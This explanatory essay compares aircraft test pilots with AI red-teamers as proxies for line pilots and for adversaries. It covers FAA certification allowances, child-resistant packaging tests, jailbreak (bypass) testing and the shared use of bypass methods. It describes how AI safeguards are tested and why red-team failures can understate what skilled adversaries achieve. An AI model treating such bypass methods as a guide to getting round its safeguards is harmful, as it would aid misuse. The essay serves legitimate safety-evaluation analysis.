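# Test pilots as stand-ins for ordinary pilots, and AI red-teamers as stand-ins for adversaries

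## Who tests airliners and AI models, and for whom they stand in

A test pilot is a specially trained pilot who flies an aircraft to find out whether it meets the certification rules. An AI red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that tries to make an AI system do what its developer means to prevent. Both are proxies, meaning that others take their results as evidence about people who were not tested. A regulator relies on the test pilot's flights when it approves an airliner that thousands of airline pilots will fly. An AI developer relies on the red team's attempts when it releases a model to a public that includes some people with bad intentions.

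Test pilots are more skilled than most of the airline pilots they represent. Red-teamers have the reverse problem, because the misusers they represent may be more skilled, better funded and more determined than they are.

### Type certification of an airliner

An airliner cannot enter service until an aviation authority has approved its design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the certificate covers the design of the aircraft and all its parts, and means that the design complies with the applicable standards. The manufacturer needs a separate production certificate before it can build the aircraft in quantity. *Airworthiness Certification* (2020), also from the FAA, puts the time needed at 5 to 9 years for a new aircraft type and 3 to 5 years for an amended certificate,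 which covers a changed version of an existing type.

The FAA divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on the aircraft and applies for the certificates. The FAA then establishes the "certification basis", the set of rules the design must meet, and may add special conditions for features the existing rules do not cover. Next the manufacturer drafts certification plans for showing compliance with each regulation by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. FAA staff audit the factory as it prepares for production. In the test phase, inspectors check that the prototype matches its drawings, and pilots fly it. The last two phases end with the type certificate and the production certificate.

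The applicant bears the burden of proof throughout. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the official flight tests cannot begin until the applicant has shown that the structure complies with the rules, that the ground inspections and tests are complete, and that the aircraft conforms to its type design. The applicant must also have given the FAA a signed report of its own flight tests, so the manufacturer's pilots have normally flown the aircraft before an FAA pilot evaluates it. However, the FAA's *Order 8110.4C CHG 7* (October 2023) allows the applicant and the FAA to test together in certain cases, such as maximum-energy braking, where a second run would be impractical. Otherwise FAA staff review the applicant's report, agree on the procedures and the sequence of tests, conduct or direct the flights, analyse the data and approve the flight manual.

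Test crews look for the worst case of each condition. The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) calls for data at the most critical weight and balance, and for tests of handling at the worst altitude at which the aircraft may operate. The guide generally recommends real flights over simulation, but it allows a simulator where, for example, a flight would be too risky or the applicant wants to show how a range of pilots perform in one specific scenario.

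### Test pilots and line pilots

The applicant's pilot is in command on most certification flights. Under an FAA order on flight test duties (2005), an FAA test pilot or someone the FAA has designated must still occupy a pilot's seat whenever the test concerns performance, flight characteristics, systems or how the pilot interacts with the cockpit, and either pilot may stop a test at any time.

A new FAA test pilot must complete a formal course within the first year of flight test duty, take a refresher every four years and fly at least 100 hours a year. The initial course, the FAA's *Flight Test Pilot/Engineer Initial Qualification*, combines practice in simulators and aircraft with data analysis and the interpretation of regulations, and its students must have an education in engineering or science. In the private sector, the National Test Pilot School (NTPS) teaches the European requirements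 to experienced pilots in its 31-week *EASA Category 1 Flight Test Course*.

Test pilots also differ from ordinary pilots in how they use this training. The FAA says its flight test crews establish an aircraft's operating limits by routinely flying well beyond the most adverse conditions the aircraft will meet in service. They may run into unexpected hazards that require "exceptional piloting skill".

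A line pilot is a qualified airline pilot who flies the aircraft in ordinary service. Line pilots are also highly trained, but they carry passengers, follow an approved manual and stay within the limits that flight tests established. They hope never to stall an airliner, whereas a test pilot may do so on purpose many times to measure how it behaves.

The certification rules require that an airliner be flyable without exceptional skill, so the test pilot has to provide evidence about pilots who lack a test pilot's special training. Some of that evidence comes from including the manoeuvres used to check a line pilot's competence under the licensing rules in the test programme for a new design. An FAA test pilot flies them to determine how the aircraft will behave in the operations the applicant wants approved. This part of the programme also tests whether the proposed minimum crew is large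 enough. The FAA also encourages its test pilots to ride in the cockpit on commercial flights and become familiar with the equipment that airline crews use.

### What developers test before they release an AI model

The AI models in question are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. No public authority in the United States issues a type certificate for such a model. The developer decides whether to release it and usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. A typical one is the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic assesses what the model can do and then describes tests of its safeguards, its honesty and its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developer intends).

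A developer concerned about misuse needs to know what the model could do for a misuser, which capability tests examine, and how hard it would be for the misuser to get that help, which safeguard tests examine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes using capability tests first, to assess whether safeguards are necessary, and then red teaming, to assess whether they are sufficient.

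A capability test begins with threat modelling, in which the developer works out plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with the model's help. The developer then chooses tasks that represent the abilities such a person would need, and sets a score above which misuse becomes a realistic possibility. Testers run the model on these tasks without safeguards. If the score stays below the threshold, the developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm and needs no safeguards against it. If the score is higher, the developer has to base the argument for release on the safeguards. Shah and colleagues call the written form of either argument a safety case, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe.

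A safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help. Developers normally use several at once. In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post about its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers (programs that estimate how likely a conversation is to be harmful), and offline detection and disruption of threats. Shah and colleagues add access restrictions, which let only vetted users reach the dangerous capabilities. In a safeguard test, these measures are in place and the testers try to get harmful help anyway.

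### Red teaming, bypass and elicitation

Suppose a school buys a homework assistant that should give hints but never full answers. Before the pupils get it, three teachers spend an afternoon trying to make it write out the full solution to a fractions exercise. The teachers are a red team. They stand in for pupils who would rather not do the work, and they try to make the assistant do what its maker wants to prevent.

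If one of the teachers goes home with the finished solution, she has found a bypass. In AI, a bypass is a way of getting harmful help despite the safeguards, and much of the literature calls it a jailbreak. Some bypasses work for only one request, while a general bypass works for nearly any request, which for the school would mean every exercise in the textbook.

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong may get it right with a calculator or a second attempt. In *Claude Opus 5*, a July 2026 commentary on the system card for Anthropic's model of that name, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed research experiments that the model had failed. He objected that no smart user would let it idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000, or watch it fail without trying to fix the problem and rerun the test. He thought the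 relevant measure was what a smart user could elicit.

Elicitation matters most in a capability test, because a low score may reflect a weak model or a tester who gave up early. It also matters in a safeguard test, because a red-teamer who gets past a refusal still needs to get a usable answer.

### How one developer describes its red team

In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases the claim on offline tests and on a programme of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", in which the company repairs the weaknesses that testers find. It also ran regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure that they no longer work, and new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers, which are programs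 that look for jailbreaks.

*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a result for the refusals it trains into the model, which are only one of its layers of safeguards.

OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A red-teamer or adversary with a flagged account would therefore face different safeguards from one with an ordinary account. The card's summary of this work lists the kinds of testing but gives no figures for how many people took part, how long they worked or what experience they had.

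### Opposite pass conditions

A pass is a test result that someone takes as grounds for approving or releasing the product. Test pilots and red-teamers both attempt something difficult, but an airliner passes when the pilot succeeds, while an AI model passes when the red-teamer fails.

| | Flight test of an airliner | Safeguard test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Test pilot | Red team |
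| Stands in for | Line pilots | Adversaries: people or groups who deliberately try to use the system for harm |
| Attempts | A manoeuvre that the rules require | To obtain a harmful result that the safeguards should block |
| Pass | The test pilot completes the manoeuvre | The red team fails to obtain the harmful result |

For example, a test pilot may cut one engine and try to hold the aircraft on a straight course. The aircraft passes if the pilot can do this within the limits that the rules set. A red team may spend a week asking a model for instructions that the developer wants to withhold, and the safeguards pass if the team gets nothing useful. A capability test works like red-teaming. The tester tries to get a high score out of the model, and the developer can do without safeguards only if the tester fails.

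Either result comes from one tester's attempt, so it depends partly on that tester's competence, effort and incentives.

Competence is the tester's ability to do what the test demands. Before assigning a pilot to a flight test, an FAA manager must be sure that the pilot has adequate experience, skills and proficiency to conduct it safely. A competent red-teamer must at least know how AI models respond to different requests, and know enough about a subject such as chemistry or computer security to judge whether an answer would help an adversary.

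Effort covers the time, the number of attempts and the money or computing power that go into a test. The FAA and the applicant agree on a written schedule before each test flight, so the crew knows when it has finished. But a red team can always try another approach, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

A tester's incentives are what they stand to gain or lose from the result. The applicant's test pilot works for the company that wants the certificate, and the FAA's test pilot works for the regulator. The FAA can also delegate some tasks to people or organisations outside the agency, under what it describes as strict oversight. Internal AI red-teamers work for the company that wants to release the model, and external ones usually depend on that company for early access.

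## What an expert's success or failure says about other people

When a trained high jumper tries her hardest and clears a bar, anyone who can jump higher would clear it too, but we still don't know whether a twelve-year-old could. If the trained jumper knocks the bar off, we can be fairly sure a twelve-year-old would too, though a better jumper might clear it.

An airliner passes its test when the test pilot succeeds, but an AI safeguard passes when the red-teamer fails, so the two results leave open how different groups of people would perform. A simple model shows who these people are and what we must assume about skill to identify them.

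### A task on one scale of skill

In a simple model, everyone has a skill between 0 and 100, and a task requires a skill of *d*, which nobody knows in advance. A person with skill *s* succeeds if *s* is at least *d* and fails otherwise. When an expert with skill *e* attempts the task, success shows that *d* is at most *e*, and failure shows that *d* is greater than *e*.

- If the expert succeeds, *d* is no higher than *e*. Anyone with a skill of *e* or more would succeed. Less skilled people might succeed or fail, depending on how far *d* lies below *e*.
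- If the expert fails, *d* is higher than *e*. Anyone with a skill of *e* or less would fail. More skilled people might succeed or fail, depending on how far *d* lies above *e*.

Suppose the test pilot has a skill of 90 and line pilots range from 50 to 80. The test pilot shuts down an engine and keeps the aircraft straight, so *d* is 90 or less. If *d* is 45, every line pilot could do the same, and if it is 65, only the better ones could. If it is 85, none of them could, and the aircraft would be unfit for airline service. The test pilot would succeed in all three cases, so the FAA can't tell from the success which one is true. If the test pilot had lost control, *d* would be above 90, and the FAA could conclude that no line pilot would manage either.

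Now suppose the best member of a red team has a skill of 70, and adversaries range from 10 to 95. The task is to get past the safeguards. If the red team fails, the difficulty *d* is above 70, so every adversary from 10 to 70 would fail too. The developer still doesn't know whether adversaries above 70 would succeed. The safeguards would stop all of them if *d* is 99, but the most skilled would get through if *d* is 75. If the red team had succeeded, the developer would know that every adversary at 70 or above could too, and would have a weakness to fix.

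Both experts are therefore better at showing that a product is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. A red team's failure shows that many adversaries, perhaps most, would also fail, whereas a test pilot's success alone doesn't show that any line pilot would succeed. However, the most able adversaries might still succeed where the red team failed, and they could probably do the most harm.

### Holding skill back

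A test pilot with a skill of 90 can fly like a pilot with a skill of 50 by using only the technique in the flight manual, reacting late and making no fine corrections. If the aircraft still stays straight, *d* is 50 or less, and the result applies to every line pilot in the example.

A red-teamer can imitate a less skilled adversary but not a more skilled one. Similarly, a fluent French speaker can test whether a phrase book is good enough for tourists by ordering dinner using only its sentences, but a tourist who knows only those sentences cannot find out how the waiter would answer a native speaker. The red team can raise its actual skill by hiring someone better or studying for longer, but a failure is then evidence only about adversaries up to the new level.

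The developer could instead make the task easier, for example by switching off one layer of safeguards during the test. If a red team at 70 still fails, the full set of safeguards should stop some adversaries above 70. The developer can't say how far above without knowing how much the missing layer adds to *d*, and nobody has units for measuring that.

A test pilot who holds back to imitate a pilot with a skill of 50 may misjudge how that pilot would fly.

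### Skill of more than one kind

The model gives everyone a single number, so it ranks people in the same order whatever they are up against. The board game Go provides a counterexample. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The programs won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any human player, but they lose to most amateurs.

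Professionals beat amateurs, KataGo beats professionals, the new programs beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the new programs. No single ranking fits all four results. It would have been wrong to conclude from professionals' losses to KataGo that no weaker player could beat it.

The weakness was also hard to remove. After Wang and colleagues found one way to beat KataGo, they added a rule to KataGo that blocked it and trained a second program to beat the repaired version. The second program found a different way. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and about 96 percent when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best humans.

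A defender of the model could reply that the relevant skill is beating KataGo, and that the new programs are very good at it. The programs also had substantial resources behind them. Training them used up to 14 percent as much computing power as had gone into KataGo, and the researchers could examine how KataGo's network evaluated any position. But this reply makes the model much less useful. A developer chooses red-teamers by their general record, such as their qualifications or the other systems they have broken. If the only skill that counts is skill against this particular set of safeguards, the developer cannot rate a tester until the tester has tried to break them, and cannot rate an adversary at all.

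Two people may also have the same overall skill for different reasons. A red-teamer may know a lot about chemistry and little about language models, while an adversary has the opposite strengths. If the red-teamer fails, the adversary may still succeed.

### Knowing what is coming

A person's skill can also change from one minute to the next. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice in a moving simulator. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover. On one run, the researchers told the pilots the aircraft would stall when it crossed a landmark three minutes later. On the other, the stall came about five seconds before the landmark, when the pilots believed they were helping with a study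 of sensory illusions. Some pilots had the surprise stall first and others had it second.

The pilots averaged about 7,000 hours of flying experience. Earlier in the same session they had practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls, and had repeated the last one until they did it well. They still had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. The same pilots flew both runs, so differences in general ability cannot explain the result. Distraction may explain part of it, because the researchers had asked the pilots to look away from the instruments and rate their sickness just as the surprise stall began. But an airline crew may also be looking at something else when a real failure occurs.

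An earlier experiment had a similar result. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news report, describes how Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots studied emergency training after several crashes in which crews had not applied what they had learned. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, Casner's team tested 18 pilots on a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots reacted later and followed the procedures less correctly when the events were surprising. Landman and colleagues point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised, and they designed their own study to fill this gap.

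Startle, the body's reaction to something sudden or threatening, may do separate harm. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, another simulator study, pilots with stronger startle responses were slower on a second, listening task. But the events that startled pilots most were not generally the ones that slowed them most. The study attributes this to other differences between the events, such as workload.

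A test pilot following an agreed schedule knows which engine will fail and roughly when. The pilot can wait before touching the controls, to imitate a slower colleague, but has already worked out what is wrong. The test pilot's success is therefore evidence that equally or more able pilots would succeed only if they also expect the failure. This limit matters less in tests of AI safeguards, because adversaries decide when to attack.

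### What only a beginner would do

Beginners often do different things from experts, whereas in the model a less able person does the same things less well. For example, a pilot may misread a warning and respond correctly to a fault that the aircraft does not have. A test pilot who is holding skill back would have to think of this mistake before imitating it. Designers also have trouble anticipating such mistakes. Boeing, for instance, overestimated how readily airline crews would deal with a fault on the 737 MAX.

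A beginner's mistake can get past a safeguard. In the example of the school testing a homework assistant, all three teachers know what a fractions exercise is for. A pupil who has misunderstood the exercise may type a question that no teacher would think to ask, and the assistant may answer it in full. But the model predicts that the pupil will fail wherever the teachers did, because the pupil is less able than they are in every ordinary sense.

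This is a reason to include some inexperienced people in a red team, but a weak reason to expect beginners in general to get past safeguards. Most odd requests fail, and a beginner who does get past a refusal may not be able to tell whether the answer is right.

### Luck and shared methods

The model also assumes that the same person always gets the same result on the same task. This is roughly true of a manoeuvre a pilot has practised, but whether someone finds a bypass depends partly on what they happen to try.

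Suppose ten red-teamers each have an independent 5 percent chance of finding a bypass in a week. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 percent, so the safeguards would pass the test more often than not. After release, 1,000 less able people try, each with a 0.5 percent chance, a tenth of a red-teamer's. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7 percent, so somebody will almost certainly find a bypass.

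An expert's failure is thus better evidence about one less able person than about a crowd of them. But the calculation exaggerates the danger if the 1,000 people copy the same few ideas from each other, because their attempts are then not independent.

Copying becomes more dangerous once someone finds a method that works, because following a method can take much less skill than finding it. Wang and colleagues needed a large amount of computing to find their strategy against KataGo, but human experts could then learn it and consistently beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

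Suppose that finding a bypass takes a skill of 85 and following the finder's instructions takes 20. A red team at 70 fails to find one, which suggests that adversaries from 10 to 70 would fail too. Then an adversary at 95 finds the bypass and shares it, and everyone from 20 upwards can use it. The red team's failure is now evidence only about adversaries below 20, although the red team made no mistake and the safeguards are the same.

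In aviation, sharing an expert's discovery benefits the public. If a test pilot finds a reliable way to handle an awkward manoeuvre, the manufacturer can put it in the flight manual and airlines can teach it. Line pilots then need less skill, so the aircraft may become safe for people who would never have found the technique themselves.

### Child-resistant packaging

Medicine bottles have to meet both kinds of pass condition, because a young child must fail to open the bottle and an adult must succeed. In the United States, the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 (PPPA) sets this requirement, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission writes the tests. The commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* describe the packaging as "significantly difficult" for children under five to open but relatively easy for adults.

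CPSC regulations for child-resistant packaging, at 16 CFR 1700.15 and 1700.20 in the online eCFR, call for tests on samples of children and older adults. A locksmith could presumably open every bottle, but that wouldn't show whether a three-year-old could, or whether a 68-year-old with weak hands could.

| | Child test | Senior-adult test |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1 to 4 groups of 50 children, aged 42 to 51 months | 100 adults aged 50 to 70, 70 percent of them women |
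| Setting | In pairs, somewhere familiar such as a nursery school | Alone, with only the instructions that come with the package |
| Time | 5 minutes, then a demonstration, then 5 more minutes | 5 minutes to open and close one package, then 1 minute for an identical one |
| Pass mark | At least 85 percent fail to open it before the demonstration, and at least 80 percent over the whole test | At least 90 percent open the first, then open and properly close the second |

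In the child test, an adult hands each of two children a package and asks them to try to open it. The children may talk, watch each other, and bang or pry at the package. After five minutes, the adult opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how. If either child has not yet used their teeth, the adult also tells the children that they can.

This procedure avoids several of the problems with using an expert's result to predict other people's. Nobody has to rate the children's skill or decide which kind of skill matters, because the test measures whether they open the package. Children may also bite the cap, which a locksmith would be unlikely to try. CPSC kept the remark about teeth in its *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), which introduced the present panels, because children bite packages at home but may be too shy to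 do so in front of a stranger. The demonstration shows what happens when somebody shares a working method, and the pass mark is lower after it.

The regulations also allow for luck. A package passes the ten-minute part of the test at once if no more than 5 of the first 50 children open it, and fails if 15 or more do. If 6 to 14 open it, the result is inconclusive and the testers bring in another 50 children, up to a total of 200. After 200 children, the package passes if no more than 40 have opened it and otherwise fails. If each child had exactly a 20 percent chance of opening the package, independently of the others, it would pass after the first 50 children about 5 percent of the time, fail about 6 percent of the time, and need more testing the rest of the time.

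The adult test has no such second chance. A package that exactly 90 percent of older adults could use would pass with a panel of 100 only about 58 percent of the time. CPSC considered adding more panels of adults for borderline cases but dropped the idea to spare manufacturers the cost. It reasoned that the packages it was most concerned about were so hard to open that they would fail anyway.

A sample still has to consist of the right people. Until the 1995 rule, the adult panel for testing child-resistant packages was aged 18 to 45, and its members stood in for older adults much as a test pilot stands in for line pilots. When CPSC compared age groups, the two hardest packages scored 95.3 and 92.5 percent with the younger panel, above the pass mark of 90, but 79.8 and 76.8 percent with people aged 51 to 70. Younger adults could also pass the test and still find the packages hard to use.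 Depending on the type, 22 to 64 percent of 800 people aged 18 to 45 called typical child-resistant packages difficult. This difficulty affected children's safety too, because adults who struggled with a cap often left it off or moved the contents to another container.

CPSC calls the older panel a "surrogate" for normal adults of all ages. It moved the test to less skilled people so that their success would also count for more skilled ones. With children, the agency had to reason from the failure of the more capable to the failure of the less capable. Some commenters wanted to test two-year-olds, who were involved in almost half of the poisonings. The agency refused because a package that defeats two-year-olds may not defeat a four-year-old. Yet its own panel stops at 51 months, which it acknowledges leaves out the most capable children the law protects, those aged 52 to 59 months, so it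 has not tested whether they can open a package that passes.

The way testers choose their panel can also distort the result. One industry commenter proposed excluding older people who could not open the child-resistant package, and CPSC replied that every package would then score 100 percent. CPSC does exclude adults who cannot open and close two ordinary packages, so a pass doesn't show whether they could use the child-resistant one. But it counts people who give up early, because they would probably give up at home too. It also warns against using a pool of regular participants, who might become trained package openers.

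An aircraft manufacturer can use much of this method, because line pilots are easy to find and can fly a simulator safely. An AI developer cannot recruit a representative panel of adversaries, because they have strong reasons not to take part. Even if it could, a pass mark of 80 percent would be far too low for a safeguard against serious harm, because an adversary who finds a general bypass can give it to everyone else, whereas a child who opens one bottle has not opened the bottles in other houses.

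## How a test pilot shows that an aircraft needs no exceptional skill

The FAA's flight tests rely mostly on a few test pilots, although a manufacturer could recruit a panel of line pilots. So that the results apply to ordinary crews, the FAA restricts how the test pilots may fly and has manufacturers add time or distance to some measurements. Test pilots also have to rate how hard they worked.

### Exceptional skill and average skill

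The main rule is section 25.143 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Ch. I (1–1–24 Edition)* (2024). It requires that a pilot be able to move smoothly from one flight condition to another "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength" and without danger of overloading the structure. This must hold under any probable operating conditions, including the sudden failure of the critical engine, the one whose loss affects the aircraft most. The FAA's *Human Factors* page lists 15 airliner rules that exclude designs requiring exceptional abilities. They cover take-off, landing, high-speed flight, automatic controls and emergency exits.

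Section 25.101(h) instead requires that the procedures behind the take-off and landing distances in the flight manual "be able to be consistently executed in service by crews of average skill", according to the August 2023 text on the website of Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC. The procedures must also use safe and reliable methods and allow for any delays reasonably expected in service.

Taken literally, these are different standards. Suppose line pilots are spread evenly between 50 and 80 on the scale of skill from the previous section, so the average is 65. A crew of average skill could carry out a procedure that needs 65, but half of all line pilots could not. Only the best sixth could fly a manoeuvre that needs 75, yet a manufacturer could argue that their skill is not exceptional. The FAA seems to treat the two phrases as equivalent, because its flight test guide describes the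 purpose of section 25.143 as checking that manoeuvres are possible "with average piloting skill". The guide doesn't specify what share of pilots must be able to fly them, so the test pilot has to judge.

Most of the practical detail is in that guide. The version in force is the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes Including Change 1* (2018). Change 1, dated September 2025, mainly concerns stalls close to the ground, tailwinds and crosswinds. A draft of Change 2 deals with vibration and buffeting. The FAA's summaries of the two changes don't mention the force limits, reaction delays or handling ratings described below. The FAA stresses that the guide is voluntary and that it will consider other ways of showing compliance. The regulations may also change. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, the key changes in an FAA proposal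 concern aircraft interiors, systems and propulsion controls.

### Ordinary techniques and deliberate mistakes

When test pilots measure a distance for the flight manual, they must follow the procedures the manufacturer has written for airline crews. A test pilot who discovers a better way of braking can't use it to shorten the distance unless the manufacturer adds it to those procedures, which average crews must be able to follow. Under another rule, section 25.105(b), no take-off flown to collect the data may require exceptional skill or alertness.

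Test pilots also deliberately make some of the mistakes that line pilots make. During take-off, the pilot raises the nose at a scheduled speed called the rotation speed. The FAA recommends a test in which the pilot does this early, by 7 percent or 10 knots, whichever is smaller. If the rotation speed is 150 knots, the test pilot raises the nose at 140. On one run the pilot raises it too rapidly, and on another at the normal rate but 2 degrees too far. Neither mistake may lengthen the take-off by more than 1 percent, which is 20 metres on a 2,000-metre take-off.

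Other runs start with the trim in the wrong position. Trim is a setting that holds the controls in place so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. The test pilot sets it as far wrong as possible without triggering the aircraft's warning, then checks that the nose isn't hard to raise and doesn't rise abruptly by itself. In a landing test, the pilot approaches 5 knots too slowly and must still be able to land without using high force or moving the controls to their limits.

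The FAA does not accept a stall warning during the take-off tests, even if the test pilot could calmly fly through it. It assumes that a line pilot who heard the warning would recover aggressively and abandon the planned flight path.

These tests measure the effect of specific errors of a specific size. The FAA describes the errors as variations it can reasonably expect in service, but somebody had to choose them, and a crew that raises the nose 20 knots early is well outside what was tested. The recommended runs also introduce one error at a time. The pilot who starts with the wrong trim still raises the nose at the scheduled speed, so the results don't directly show what would happen if a tired crew made both errors.

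### Limits on control force

Section 25.143(d) sets the largest forces, in pounds, that a pilot may need to apply to the control wheel or the rudder pedals:

| | Pitch (nose up or down) | Roll (one wing up) | Yaw (nose left or right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term, two hands available | 75 | 50 | – |
| Short term, one hand available | 50 | 25 | – |
| Short term, pedals | – | – | 150 |
| Long term | 10 | 5 | 20 |

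Short-term forces are those the pilot holds after a failure or a change such as lowering the flaps, until there is time to adjust the trim. They exclude momentary peaks. Long-term forces are those the pilot cannot readily trim away. The one-handed limits apply when the pilot needs the other hand for something else, such as the engine controls during a landing.

In one test, the pilot extends the flaps as fast as they will go while slowing the aircraft to match, without adjusting the trim. The pilot must not have to push or pull on the wheel with more than 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms) of force.

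Controls that are too light are also a problem, because a pilot might overstress the aircraft by accident. The FAA generally accepts a design if a pilot in steady manoeuvres would have to apply at least 50 pounds of force to reach the limit of the structure's strength.

An instrument can measure these forces, and its reading doesn't depend on the pilot's strength. Measurement depends less on the tester than any other way of applying a test pilot's results to line pilots. But the FAA calls for measuring the forces that seem excessive, and it describes compliance with most of section 25.143 as primarily a matter of the pilot's qualitative judgment. A strong pilot may not notice that a control is heavy enough to need measuring.

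The limits are also based on an assumption about how strong pilots are. Many pilots, particularly women, cannot exert the short-term forces in the table, so an aircraft can meet every limit and still need more strength than some of its pilots have.

### Waiting after an engine failure

To test whether an aircraft stays controllable when an engine fails, the crew cuts the fuel to one engine in straight and level flight. The test pilot recognises the failure, waits two seconds, and then recovers. The FAA includes the wait to allow for the delays it expects in service. The pilot may not touch the engine, propeller or trim controls during the recovery, and the aircraft fails if it banks more than 45 degrees.

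The test pilot's skill makes no difference during the two-second wait. An aircraft that rolled at a steady 25 degrees a second would reach 50 degrees in that time and fail the test.

But the two seconds begin only when the pilot recognises the failure. Suppose an aircraft rolls at 15 degrees a second. A test pilot who recognises the failure in half a second starts to recover after 2.5 seconds, at a bank of 37.5 degrees, and may well keep the bank below 45 degrees. A line pilot who takes 1.5 seconds to recognise it, and then the same two seconds to act, starts at 52.5 degrees. The fixed wait corrects for slow reactions after recognition, but not for the test pilot's advantage in knowing that an engine is about to fail. That advantage matters because the airline pilots in Landman's experiment did worse when a stall surprised them. Two seconds is also only an estimate, and manufacturers' assumptions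 about pilots' reactions have sometimes been badly wrong.

### Stopping on the runway

The FAA's most detailed allowances are for a rejected take-off, in which the crew stops on the runway instead of leaving the ground. The flight manual gives the accelerate-stop distance, measured from where the aircraft starts rolling to where it stops. This distance depends on V1, the speed by which the pilot must have decided whether to stop and, if stopping, have taken the first action.

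An amendment that took effect in March 1978 was meant to clarify and standardise how manufacturers allowed for delays. It introduced a separate engine-failure speed, which V1 had to exceed by at least the speed the aircraft gained while the test pilot recognised the failure and took the first action. Stopping a typical airliner takes three actions, one each on the brakes, the throttles and the spoilers, which are panels that reduce the wings' lift. The amendment added two seconds for delays in the second and third actions. Manufacturers had to assume that the aircraft kept accelerating beyond V1 during this time, with its working engines at take-off power.

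In March 1998, the FAA replaced the two seconds of acceleration with the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at V1. At a V1 of 140 knots, or about 72 metres per second, this adds 144 metres.

The newer allowance is smaller. Suppose an aircraft with one failed engine gains 1 metre per second of speed every second, and loses 3 metres per second every second when it brakes. Under the 1978 method, it would cover 146 metres in the two seconds and then need about 49 metres more to stop from its higher speed, for a total of about 195 metres. But the 1998 amendment was stricter in other respects, because it made manufacturers calculate the distance for fully worn brakes, and for wet runways as well as dry ones.

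For a present-day test, pilots from both the manufacturer and the FAA repeat the stop until the times are representative. They keep their feet on the rudder pedals, away from the brakes, until the engine fails. The manufacturer then converts their times as follows:

| Interval | Time in the manual's calculation |
|---|---|
| Engine failure to first action | Measured time, but at least 1 second |
| First to second action | Measured time |
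| Second to third action | Measured time |
| Each later action | Measured time plus 1 second, or plus 2 if one crew member must tell another to act |
| Extra allowance | Distance covered in 2 seconds at V1 |

A test pilot who brakes 0.6 seconds after the failure therefore gets no credit for the 0.4 seconds saved. The manufacturer also can't reduce the two-second allowance by fitting automatic spoilers, although these may save time for a real crew.

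With the same figures for acceleration and braking, 144 metres would let a crew begin to stop about one and a half seconds later than the manual assumes, but not a full two seconds later, because the aircraft gains speed during the delay. The FAA says that the allowance is for carrying out the procedure and gives no extra time to decide. A crew that is still deciding at V1 may use up the distance before it starts to brake.

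The allowance is useful because it converts a difference between pilots into metres of runway. Nobody has a comparable unit for the extra advantages that some developers give their red teams. But the runway calculation still depends on how late a line pilot is likely to act, which can't be measured by timing a test pilot.

### Landing

For landings, much of the allowance comes from a rule for airlines rather than from the design rules. The landing distance in the manual starts when the aircraft is 50 feet above the runway and ends when it stops. For the part on the ground, the manufacturer uses the measured delay before each of the first two braking actions or one second, whichever is longer. The one-second minimum may not apply if an approved automatic device, such as automatic brakes or spoilers, performs the action.

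The airborne part of the landing can be surprisingly demanding. In one method the FAA accepts, test pilots fly approaches at angles between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees and aim to touch down while sinking at 2 to 6 feet per second. The manufacturer fits a formula to the results and uses it to calculate the distance for a 3.5-degree approach and a touchdown at 8 feet per second, which is firmer than any touchdown the pilots aimed for.

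The FAA illustrates the method with five landings that took between 5.6 and 9.6 seconds from 50 feet to touchdown. The formula gives 5.06 seconds and a distance of 1,100 feet (335 metres), so the figure for the manual is shorter than any of the five landings. However, the FAA says the result should not be less than 90 percent of the shortest value that the pilots demonstrated within their targets.

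Passengers would dislike it if a line pilot regularly landed like this, so the FAA allows the method only for aircraft that will fly under an operating rule with its own safety margin. For airline jets, section 121.195(b) requires the airline to show before departure that the aircraft could stop within 60 percent of the length of the runway at its destination.

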